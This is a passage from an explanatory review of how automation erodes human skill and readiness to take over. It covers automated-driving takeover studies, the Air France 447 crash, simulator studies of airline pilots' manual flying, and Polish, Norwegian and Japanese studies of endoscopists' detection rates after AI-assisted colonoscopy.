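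Drivers take longer to resume control when they are not under time pressure. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* tested 26 drivers who either monitored the system or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. It reports that their takeover times were substantially longer than those in earlier literature. Drivers who had been reading were slower and varied more from one another. Unhurried drivers may use the extra seconds to look around. If so, a fast takeover is not necessarily a good one. An urgent warning may get hands onto the wheel before the driver has understood the traffic, which shortens t(act) without shortening t(understand).

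Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies is the best evidence that the number of handovers matters. Drivers took over faster if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They were also faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not using a handheld device or doing a visual task, and when the warning used sound or vibration.

An earlier takeover could help because the driver learns what the warning sounds like, practises the sequence of movements and discovers that the automation does hand over. This last effect resembles how people detect more signals when signals are common, because they expect them. The meta-analysis cannot separate these explanations, and the earlier takeover usually happened minutes rather than months before. Even so, an average over several handovers overstates how prepared drivers are for their first.

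Real handovers are much further apart than those in experiments. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, a review of research on attention in partially automated cars, cite an analysis of a car on public roads that required something from its driver only every 150 to 250 miles, or every 2.3 to 3.8 hours at 65 miles an hour. None of the drives in the 20 papers they list lasted longer than an hour. One experiment put 15 critical events into 40 minutes, about one every 2.7 minutes. Nine papers report experiments with a single critical event, which are closer to real conditions but show only how a driver responds the first time.

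Only two of the 20 papers used real roads, one with 22 drivers for an hour and the other with ten drivers for about 13 minutes. The rest used simulators, where a mistake cannot hurt anyone. McWilliams and Ward also left out studies in which drivers did other tasks, because they wanted to study people who use the automation as intended. Their conclusion that drivers become less able to respond therefore does not depend on drivers looking at their phones. But their review also does not cover drivers who are doing something else when they are asked to take over, which is common.

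Monitoring automation can wear drivers down. In a simulator experiment described by Chong and Baldwin (2021) in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, drivers supervising an automated car had steadily shrinking pupils, reported more mind wandering towards the end and tended to respond more slowly to sounds. Other results are mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in the meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found a poor level of mental workload under partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Only some of the studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

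These differences probably depend on what the automation leaves the driver to do. In two simulator experiments with 24 and 27 participants, an event that required intervention occurred about once every three minutes. Participants responded quickly to conspicuous events, such as a pedestrian crossing or a car braking ahead, but often did not react to a less obvious failure of the automation itself. A clear takeover request would make such a failure conspicuous too.

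### The handover on Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, published its final report in July 2012.

Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes the aircraft uses to measure its airspeed, and the airspeed readings became inconsistent. Shortly after 02:10 UTC, while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The captain had gone to rest some minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit.

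A warning announced the disconnection, and within about two seconds the copilot who was flying said that he had the controls. This was an excellent takeover by the measure used in most driving experiments, but the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

The pilot took over from the autopilot an aircraft that behaved differently from usual. Normally, the A330's computers limit how far a pilot can raise the nose, so the aircraft cannot stall. A stall occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. When the airspeed data became unreliable, the computers removed this protection and also changed how the aircraft responded when the pilot rolled it left or right. The pilot needed to know about these changes before making large stick movements at an altitude where the thin air leaves less room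 for error.

When the autopilot disconnected, Air France 447 was flying level with working engines and needed no dramatic correction. The procedure for unreliable airspeed called for holding a known nose angle and thrust setting while the crew sorted out the instruments. The airspeed on the left-hand display was invalid for only 29 seconds. But the pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet and lost speed. About 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound and continued without a break for 54 seconds. The pilot mostly kept pulling the nose up, and the crew never formally identified the stall.

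In the inequality above, t(notice) was close to zero. The crew had about 45 seconds to understand the situation before it became far more dangerous, but they did not understand it in that time or in the three and a half minutes that followed.

The copilot at the controls had almost 3,000 flying hours and the other copilot more than 6,500, but on a long-haul aircraft most such hours pass with the autopilot on. The BEA found that neither had trained at high altitude in flying the aircraft by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Total hours are therefore a poor measure of practice for this handover, because a pilot can gain thousands of them without ever flying by hand at high altitude.

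Losing reliable airspeed in cruise was also rare. The BEA examined 13 earlier cases involving the A330 or the closely related A340, which airlines had been flying around the world for more than 15 years. An individual pilot therefore had little chance of learning from experience what such a failure looked like, and real handovers could not have given pilots the practice they needed.

The investigators recommended that European regulators require pilots to regularly practise hand-flying an approach to a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. Regulators later changed their training rules. Landing by hand on a clear day uses some of the same movements as stall recovery, but it doesn't give pilots practice in judging how a heavy aircraft responds in thin air without its protections.

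### What lack of practice does not explain

The crews in the 13 earlier cases had a similar failure and did not crash. The comparison is rough because the failures differed in duration and weather, but it means that crews could usually handle losing their airspeed readings in cruise. Something else contributed to the Air France 447 crash, and the BEA identified several possible factors.

One was startle. The BEA concluded that surprise played a major part in both the early, excessive stick movements and the crew's failure to understand what was happening. More hand-flying might have made those movements gentler, but a pilot who schedules an hour of manual flight knows when it will start, so the exercise does not reproduce the shock of losing the autopilot at night, near storms. The investigators therefore also recommended training crews to manage unexpected situations, with surprise built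 into the simulator exercises.

The displays made the situation harder to understand. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the crew saw no explicit message about it and had to infer the reason for the handover from its consequences. The A330 did not show them the angle at which the wings met the air, which would have revealed the stall directly. Guidance bars on the main display disappeared and reappeared, and at times may have encouraged the pilot to raise the nose.

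The stall warning could mislead the pilots. When the measured airspeed became very low, the computers treated the angle-of-attack measurements as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose was wrong, when it was necessary to recover from the stall. Practice with the real warning logic might have prepared him for this, but changing the logic would also protect pilots who have never practised.

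Coordination also broke down. The captain left the cockpit without clearly settling how the copilots should divide the work. The A330's two control sticks do not move together, so the second copilot could not feel that his colleague was still pulling back. He called out that the aircraft was climbing but could not easily see why it continued to climb. To understand the situation after taking over, each member of a team also has to find out what the others are doing.

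Blaming one of these causes does not make the others less to blame. A well-practised pilot might have held the nose steady and given the crew time to recover from the surprise, and a clear message about the airspeeds might have led an unpractised pilot to the right procedure. We cannot tell from a single accident how often either change would have been enough.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He was the most experienced of the three pilots, with nearly 11,000 flying hours, and had not been at the controls during the initial shock. He found the aircraft falling at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose above the horizon. Alarms were starting and stopping, and his two colleagues could not tell him what had happened. He had less than three minutes to work it out, and he did not identify the stall either.

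## Simulator studies of pilots who seldom fly by hand

In a simulator, researchers can turn off the automation for many pilots under the same conditions. This makes the effects of lost practice easier to study than in an accident such as Air France 447, where other factors also contributed. They still have to decide what counts as manual flying skill. Some measure how closely pilots follow a flight path. Others count errors that would matter on a real flight, or test whether pilots know where they are.

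### Four months without practice

In the classic experiment, published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained two groups to fly on instruments in a simulator, one with twice as much training as the other, and tested both again after four months without practice. Participants had forgotten enough of the procedures (the fixed sequences of steps for operating the aircraft) to matter in practice. Their control of the aircraft had declined in only some respects, and not by enough to matter.

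Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, use this result to distinguish two kinds of skill. Hand-eye skills include scanning the instruments and moving the controls. Cognitive skills include remembering the next step, tracking the aircraft's position, doing mental calculations and recognising that something is abnormal. Pilots who have learned hand-eye skills well need only occasional practice to keep them, but cognitive skills need frequent practice however well pilots first learned them.

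One plausible reason is that a pilot who steers towards a pointer sees each error as it happens and can correct it, while a forgotten step often leaves nothing to see. Small losses also add up over a procedure. A pilot who remembers each of ten steps with a probability of 99% gets the whole procedure right 90% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 60%. (This assumes that the steps are independent and that no checklist helps.)

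Arthur and colleagues found a similar difference in 1998, in the meta-analysis of 53 studies that supplied the trend for the decay curve described earlier. They measured skill loss as

d = (average score after the break − average score before it) / standard deviation.

In the meta-analysis, the effect size d was −0.01 after less than a day without practice and −1.4 after more than a year. At −1.4, the average person performs about as well after the break as someone at the 8th percentile did before it. People lost less skill in physical tasks than in cognitive ones, and less in tasks scored on speed than in tasks scored on accuracy. Flying an approach by hand is a physical task, but examiners score it on accuracy, so the meta-analysis doesn't clearly predict how well pilots retain it.

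Thorough training may only delay the loss of manual control skill. In an experiment with 465 students, those who had practised a tracking task for eight hours did better than those who had practised for one, but after two years without practice the two groups performed equally well. Unlike these students, airline pilots have had far more than eight hours of practice and don't stop flying, although the autopilot does most of the flying.

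### Thirty pilots and the licence standard

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) tested 30 pilots from US airlines on five basic manoeuvres: a take-off, an engine failure during take-off, a holding pattern, an instrument approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. The pilots flew on raw data, meaning without automatic thrust, a map display or a flight director, which shows how to steer. They received no briefing on the manoeuvres.

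A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A 4 met the US standard for an airline pilot's licence, a 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected, and a 2 meant large deviations lasting more than ten seconds. The average grades were significantly below 4. Pilots did best on take-offs, averaging 3.2, and worst on the holding pattern, averaging less than 2.4. Ordinary take-offs still involve the basic instruments, whereas pilots rarely if ever fly a holding pattern on raw data. The grades match how much pilots practise each manoeuvre, although the holding pattern may simply be harder.

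The pilots had a higher opinion of their skill. All of them agreed, and 53% strongly agreed, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data. But 79% also agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined. They seem to have known that they were getting worse, but not by how much, so an airline that waits for pilots to ask for more practice may wait too long.

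The same share of pilots, 79%, said in another answer that they often practised basic instrument skills. Some may have counted flying by hand with the flight director on, where the pilot follows its commands. The survey question about hand-flying did not separate this from flying on raw data.

Gillen had no earlier grades for these pilots and no comparison group that regularly flew on raw data. The study therefore shows that they performed below the licence standard, but not that they had ever performed above it.

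### Hand control and navigation in a Boeing 747

Casner and colleagues tested both the hand-eye and the cognitive skills of 16 volunteers, all active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two said they did so with both off. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it.

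For the hand-eye test, the pilots flew a programmed route with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director and automatic thrust, and then by hand on raw data. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. On the approach, they counted an error only when the pilot drifted so far that a guidance pointer reached the end of its scale. This happened in 3 of 64 cases, and each time the pilot noticed quickly and broke off the approach.

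During the missed approach, pilots strayed from the assigned speed in 38% of cases when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic thrust on, compared with 6% when they had neither aid. Rusty manual skills explain this poorly, because the errors were rarer when pilots did more by hand. Pilots may have had difficulty combining automatic thrust with manual steering.

The pilots did much worse on the navigation test. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon and set a course to it, but seven misjudged where to break off the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a recorded error. The serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out the aircraft's position and decide what to do next, tasks that the computer and its map normally make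 easy.

In the last test, Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warnings of instrument failure and then introduced three failures, the equivalent of silent errors in deferral. The pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases but often did not respond effectively. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it until they had left their assigned altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who had not checked the other altimeters and seven of the eleven who had.

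The third failure made every airspeed reading wrong, much as on Air France 447. Fifteen pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better in any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may be limited to a few familiar failures, so it doesn't prepare pilots for others.

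The other pilot in the cockpit worked for the researchers and gave no advice. This probably made the participants' results worse, since a real copilot would have caught some of the errors. But the participants were volunteers, who may be more skilled or more confident than the average pilot, and this probably had the opposite effect.

Casner and colleagues also asked pilots about their thoughts about every two minutes. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers suggest that pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the skill of doing it themselves. The correlation would also appear if some pilots were simply less attentive during the session and had lost no skill.

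### Sixteen landings a month or three

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots who differed in how often they landed an aircraft. They tested 126 pilots from one European airline, which chose them at random. The study compared pilots by fleet (short-haul Airbus A320 or long-haul A340) and by rank, with captains and first officers (copilots) from each fleet.

The pilots flew a ten-minute raw-data approach to Munich in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. They followed two pointers, one showing whether the aircraft was left or right of the runway's centreline and the other whether it was above or below the correct descent path. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that pilots in the long-haul fleet flew less accurately and fleet predicted accuracy better than rank did. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or years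 since flight school.

Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, analysed how the pilots used the control stick on the same flights. For each of the four groups, the table gives the share of time in which pilots moved the stick to tilt the aircraft sideways and raise or lower its nose at the same time. The last column covers the demanding part of the approach, between 1,000 and 270 feet.

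| Group | Pilots | Average age | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days | Both directions at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 6 | 16.1 | 30% |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 12 | 2.4 | 46% |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 18 | 16.6 | 28% |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 24 | 3.5 | 47% |

Flight instructors advise Airbus pilots to correct one direction at a time, because combined movements take more attention and make it harder to see the effect of each. Pilots in both long-haul groups combined movements more often than the short-haul pilots did. Age cannot explain this pattern, because the long-haul first officers were younger and more recently trained than the short-haul captains.

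Haslbeck and colleagues measured deviations from the ideal path in dots, the marks on the pointer's scale. The licence standard allows a maximum of one dot either side. They calculated the root mean square error, or RMSE, which combines a constant offset with variation around it:

RMSE² = (average deviation)² + (standard deviation)².

A pilot who stays exactly 0.3 dots right of the centreline has an RMSE of 0.3. So does a pilot who weaves around the centreline with a standard deviation of 0.3. Combining the published subgroup averages gives these deviations for the two fleets, averaged over the two pointers:

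| Height above ground | Short-haul pilots | Long-haul pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 to 1,000 feet | 0.12 dots | 0.29 dots |
| 1,000 to 270 feet | 0.15 dots | 0.29 dots |
| 270 to 50 feet | 0.42 dots | 0.65 dots |

Long-haul pilots deviated about twice as much before they could see the runway, and about one and a half times as much after that. The average deviation in both fleets was still below the licence limit.

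Some of the deviation may have come from pilots choosing to save effort. Haslbeck and colleagues found that some pilots corrected small errors continually, while others accepted a steady offset. Among short-haul pilots, 32 of 69 kept correcting actively through most of the approach without changing strategy, compared with 9 of 57 long-haul pilots. But between 1,000 and 270 feet, long-haul pilots who corrected actively still deviated about twice as much as short-haul pilots who did the same, so the choice of strategy explains little of the difference between the fleets.

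An earlier paper, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), compared only the two most different groups, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers, using data apparently from the first part of the same project. The captains' average deviations were more than twice as large as the first officers', a difference far too clear to attribute to chance. Seven captains exceeded the one-dot limit at some point, compared with two first officers, but this difference is less certain (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p of about 0.07).

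### Kept, but less precise

Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots had largely kept their manual control skills, while Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that lack of practice erodes them. The two teams used very different measures, which may explain the apparent conflict.

Casner and colleagues and the team that tested the European long-haul pilots can both be right, because a skill can become measurably worse and remain good enough. Casner and colleagues counted an approach error only when a pointer reached the end of its scale, normally two dots from the centre, whereas the long-haul pilots' average deviation was 0.29 dots. If Casner's team had tested those pilots, it would probably have recorded few errors and judged their hand control largely intact. If the 747 pilots had flown the approach to Munich, an analysis of their deviations might have shown that they were less precise than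 short-haul pilots.

All of Casner and colleagues' pilots flew the same long-haul aircraft, so the study had no group with much more practice. It found no relationship between recent practice and errors in hand control, but with 16 pilots and few errors, it could have detected only a very strong one. Haslbeck and Hoermann had a much better chance of finding an effect because they compared pilots who landed about 16 times a month with pilots who landed two or three times.

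Task difficulty may have contributed to the apparent conflict. The gusty wind at Munich forced pilots to make frequent corrections, which made fine control more important. No one has tested this by having the same pilots fly both scenarios, so it remains a guess. The difference in measures alone is enough to explain most of the conflict.

Neither Haslbeck study tested navigation or the diagnosis of failed instruments, so these other airline studies neither support nor contradict Casner and colleagues' finding about cognitive skills. Casner and colleagues' comparison of hand control with navigation also has a weakness, because there is no common scale for comparing speed errors with wrong headings. The navigation tasks may always have been harder. Mengelkoch and colleagues provide better evidence that cognitive skills decay faster, because they tested the same people before and after the break.

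Most work that a model defers to a person depends more on cognitive skill than on hand control. A radiologist or content moderator must recognise what is unusual and decide what to do about it. If these skills are more like navigation and fault diagnosis than steering, the operator may lose them sooner than a pilot loses hand control. The comparison is imperfect because reading a scan, unlike flying, does not involve keeping track of a changing situation.

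### Recent practice or a different aircraft

In the studies by Haslbeck and his colleagues, every pilot with little recent practice flew the A340 and every pilot with a lot flew the A320. The A340 is more than four times as heavy and less agile, and it approaches the runway at about 154 knots compared with 137. Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, and the licence limits are the same for both, but the researchers acknowledge that pilots may not be able to fly them in exactly the same way. They could not separate the effect of practice on stick movements from the effect of the aircraft.

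Before the 2014 study, the long-haul captains had also spent more of their last two simulator sessions on executive decisions, while the short-haul first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. This too is a difference in practice, but it means the number of landings alone may not explain the captains' larger deviations.

Testing long-haul pilots in an A320 simulator would not fully solve the problem, because they would be less familiar with the aircraft. A better test would give randomly chosen long-haul pilots extra hand-flying on their usual aircraft and compare them with colleagues who carried on as before.

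A study that did not rely on comparing long-haul and short-haul fleets makes disuse a more credible explanation. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) gave pilots a difficult manual flying task, and an examiner judged that a significant proportion of them flew it poorly. Their performance depended more on how much they had flown by hand recently than on how much they had done so over the longer term. The effect of recent practice was clear in how well they held their airspeed, which other researchers have linked to accidents. Ebbatson proposed repeating the study with long-haul pilots because he expected a stronger effect among them.

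His result is a correlation. Pilots who fly well may enjoy flying by hand and switch off the autopilot more often, so good performance could lead to practice as well as result from it. This is less of a problem when comparing fleets, because the route largely determines how many landings a pilot makes.

Gillen, by contrast, found no significant difference in grades between 18 pilots of narrowbody aircraft, who may make 12 to 15 landings in 20 hours of flying, and 12 pilots of widebody aircraft, who typically make two. With groups this small, he was likely to detect a difference only if it was about one standard deviation or more. The difference in flight-path deviation between the European fleets was larger, at about one and a half standard deviations. But a five-point grade is less precise than a continuous recording of the flight path, and two pilots who deviate by 0.15 and 0.29 dots could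 easily get the same grade.

Gillen offers another explanation, that the widebody pilots' greater experience of older, less automated aircraft may have made up for their fewer landings. If so, earlier experience protects skill for longer than Haslbeck and Hoermann's results imply. Gillen's narrowbody pilots may also have flown most of their landings with the flight director on, which would have given them little more practice on raw data than the widebody pilots had.

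### Effort that accuracy can hide

Ebbatson also analysed how quickly and how far pilots moved the controls. In one experiment, he and his colleagues had pilots fly one approach with even thrust and another with uneven thrust, which pulls the aircraft to one side. With uneven thrust, the pilots made slower and larger sideways corrections and larger rudder movements. Measuring only the flight path would have missed this change, because they followed the path about equally well both times.

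An operator's accuracy can therefore stay the same while the work becomes harder. In the European study, long-haul pilots moved the stick more and flew less precisely. Gillen argues that pilots who are competent at basic instrument flying need less attention to control the aircraft, which leaves more for managing the flight. If that is right, a decline in hand control might first appear as a missed turn or a late descent, which an examiner would attribute to poor navigation. Hand-eye and cognitive skills would then be harder to separate in a busy cockpit than in Mengelkoch and colleagues' experiment.

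This would also affect how an organisation should test its operators. Practised and unpractised operators can be equally accurate when tested on the task alone. Adding a second task, such as talking to air traffic control while flying by hand, would make it harder for unpractised operators to compensate with extra effort.

### Skill that pilots may never have had

A pilot can perform badly without automation because a skill has decayed or because the pilot never fully learned it. None of the airline studies tested the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so they have only indirect evidence for distinguishing the two causes.

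In Gillen's sample, 46% of pilots had spent two years or less on aircraft without electronic displays and flight management computers, so some may never have become fluent at flying an airliner on raw data. Casner and colleagues' pilots all said they had received considerable training in beacon navigation early in their careers, so their skills more likely decayed, but nobody had recorded how good they once were. Casner and colleagues also warn that hand-eye skills last only if pilots first master them, so future pilots with less basic training might not retain them as well.

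Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization found many pilots deficient in basic hand-flying and too reliant on automation, because training and guidance had not kept up with cockpit technology. Leonidov (2025) writes in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* that pilots who have flown light aircraft extensively by hand often bring stronger manual skills to an automated cockpit. Leonidov still relies on research from the 1970s for the rates at which different skills decay.

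An operator whose skill has decayed may recover it with a short refresher, while one who never learned it needs full training. Bainbridge's concern about later generations of plant operators applies here too. A model's first operators once did the work themselves, so a good result among them would be little evidence of how their replacements would perform.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's long-haul pilots probably had the skill at the start of their careers. They shared an airline and a training scheme with the short-haul pilots, who flew precisely. The ages of the four groups also suggest a typical career: first officer on short flights, first officer on long ones, captain on short flights, then captain on long ones. If most pilots followed that path, many of the short-haul captains had already spent years making only two or three landings a month. These captains were 43 on average and back to about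 17 landings a month, and they handled the stick much like the airline's youngest first officers.

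## Endoscopists' detection rates after routine use of AI

Gillen, like Casner and colleagues, had no earlier scores for the pilots he tested, so he could not measure how much skill they had lost. For colonoscopy, researchers can calculate earlier scores from ordinary medical records. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the same doctors' work before and after an AI system came into routine use.

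In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well an endoscopist searches is the adenoma detection rate, or ADR:

ADR = colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma / all colonoscopies.

A higher ADR goes with better protection against cancer. But the rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. It is a share of all patients examined, because nobody knows how many had an adenoma that the doctor missed. Suppose 40% of patients have an adenoma and the doctor finds it in 70% of them. The ADR is then 28%. It would fall to about 22% if the doctor found adenomas in only 55% of the patients who had them, or if the doctor searched as well as before but only 31% of patients had one. Most of the dispute about the Polish study is over which of these happened.

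### Four Polish centres

The AI system marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Four Polish centres introduced it between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a screening trial. From then on, it switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors could not choose which patients to examine with it.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

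Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers also adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, and found an odds ratio of 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The odds are p / (1 − p) for a detection rate p, so the original rate of 28.4% would fall to about 21.5%, with an interval from about 17% to 26%. The adjustment hardly changed the estimate, but the interval allows a fall of about two to eleven percentage points.

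Endoscopists still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy. The additional growths they missed were apparently less dangerous, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate change.

The fall was also very uneven. Among the five female endoscopists, the ADR dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women performed about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for about two thirds of the overall fall. The statistical model had a separate baseline for each endoscopist, but apparently a single effect of AI for all of them. If the effect varied between endoscopists, the published interval understates the uncertainty.

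### A different set of patients

The date of a colonoscopy determined whether it used AI, but the patients in the two periods were not comparable. Patients in the second period were slightly younger (median age 59 compared with 62), which would lower the ADR, and more of them were men (45% compared with 38%), which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the fall is more striking because men and sedated patients, both more common in the second period, usually have higher detection rates. The argument about sedation is weak, since sedation made no clear difference in their own data. The adjustment for age was also coarse, with only two groups (under 60 and 60 or older), and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

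A bigger change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that this increase might have left doctors more tired or with less time. That is possible, but the figures overstate the change in workload because they cover only diagnostic colonoscopies and omit the screening work that took up part of the doctors' schedules before January.

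The change in patients is a more serious problem. People who had been on a waiting list may have had less urgent reasons for a colonoscopy and fewer adenomas. The ADR would then fall even if the doctors searched as well as before. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the suspension could have affected the result.

The colonoscopies with AI make this explanation more credible. In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, also below the original 28.4%. Either these patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors' own searching had become so much worse that AI made up for only about half of the loss.

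Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation, which would matter well beyond Poland if it is correct. They cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the ADR by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in such trials search less well on their days without AI, part of that increase comes from a worse comparison group. The Polish data cannot show which explanation is right. Data from comparable centres that had not introduced AI would have helped, because the suspension of screening would have affected them too.

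The two centres with the highest initial ADRs had the largest falls, which the researchers told The Hospitalist they had not expected. Chance may explain part of this pattern, because a centre that does unusually well in one period will often do less well in the next, even if nothing has changed. This regression to the mean does not readily explain why the average of all four centres fell.

### Three months with plenty of practice

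Osmani also asked whether doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had changed their habits. The amount of practice supports his doubt. In the second period, the endoscopists performed 648 colonoscopies without AI, only 18% fewer than in the first, and another 734 with it. Unlike long-haul pilots who land two or three times a month, they were still practising regularly. Skill decay from lack of practice is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, even if all of it was due to AI.

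A change in how the doctors searched is a more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they have to make decisions without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marker may keep searching the same way when working without it.

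In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less alarming interpretation, skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each image and more on making sure the camera has covered the whole bowel wall. This shift would cause harm only when the AI was off or wrong.

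The Polish study's data can't distinguish between these interpretations, because they don't include eye movements or how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. A shorter withdrawal would have been evidence of haste or reduced effort. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and two of his coauthors described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for clinical trials to test whether the effect is real.

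### Results from Norway and Japan

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such fall. It followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori was also a senior author of the Polish study.

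The Norwegian researchers recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, rather than the ADR. The two countries' rates are therefore not directly comparable, but their changes over time are informative.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
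| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval includes a small improvement, but also a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. It overlaps with the interval from the Polish study, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do.

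Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI mainly changes how doctors search, they might return to their old habits once it is gone. The fall in detection rates would then be temporary, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

The Norwegian and Polish results may differ for at least two other reasons. First, the Norwegian measure ignores polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have missed mainly small ones, since their detection of advanced adenomas did not change. Second, the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Some disliked the system's sound signal, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may be less enthusiastic about such software. If these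 doctors took little notice of it, they are unlikely to have become dependent on it.

The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret. They were still learning, and the last phase came on average 17 months after the first. Ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre for three years. It had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors used it in some procedures and not in others, as in Poland. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors with an initial ADR of at least 25% improved in their unaided procedures, while those who started lower showed no significant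 change.

This is the best evidence against a lasting loss under continued use, because the Norwegian explanation about timing does not apply. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes the result as reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also wrongly states that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were experienced.

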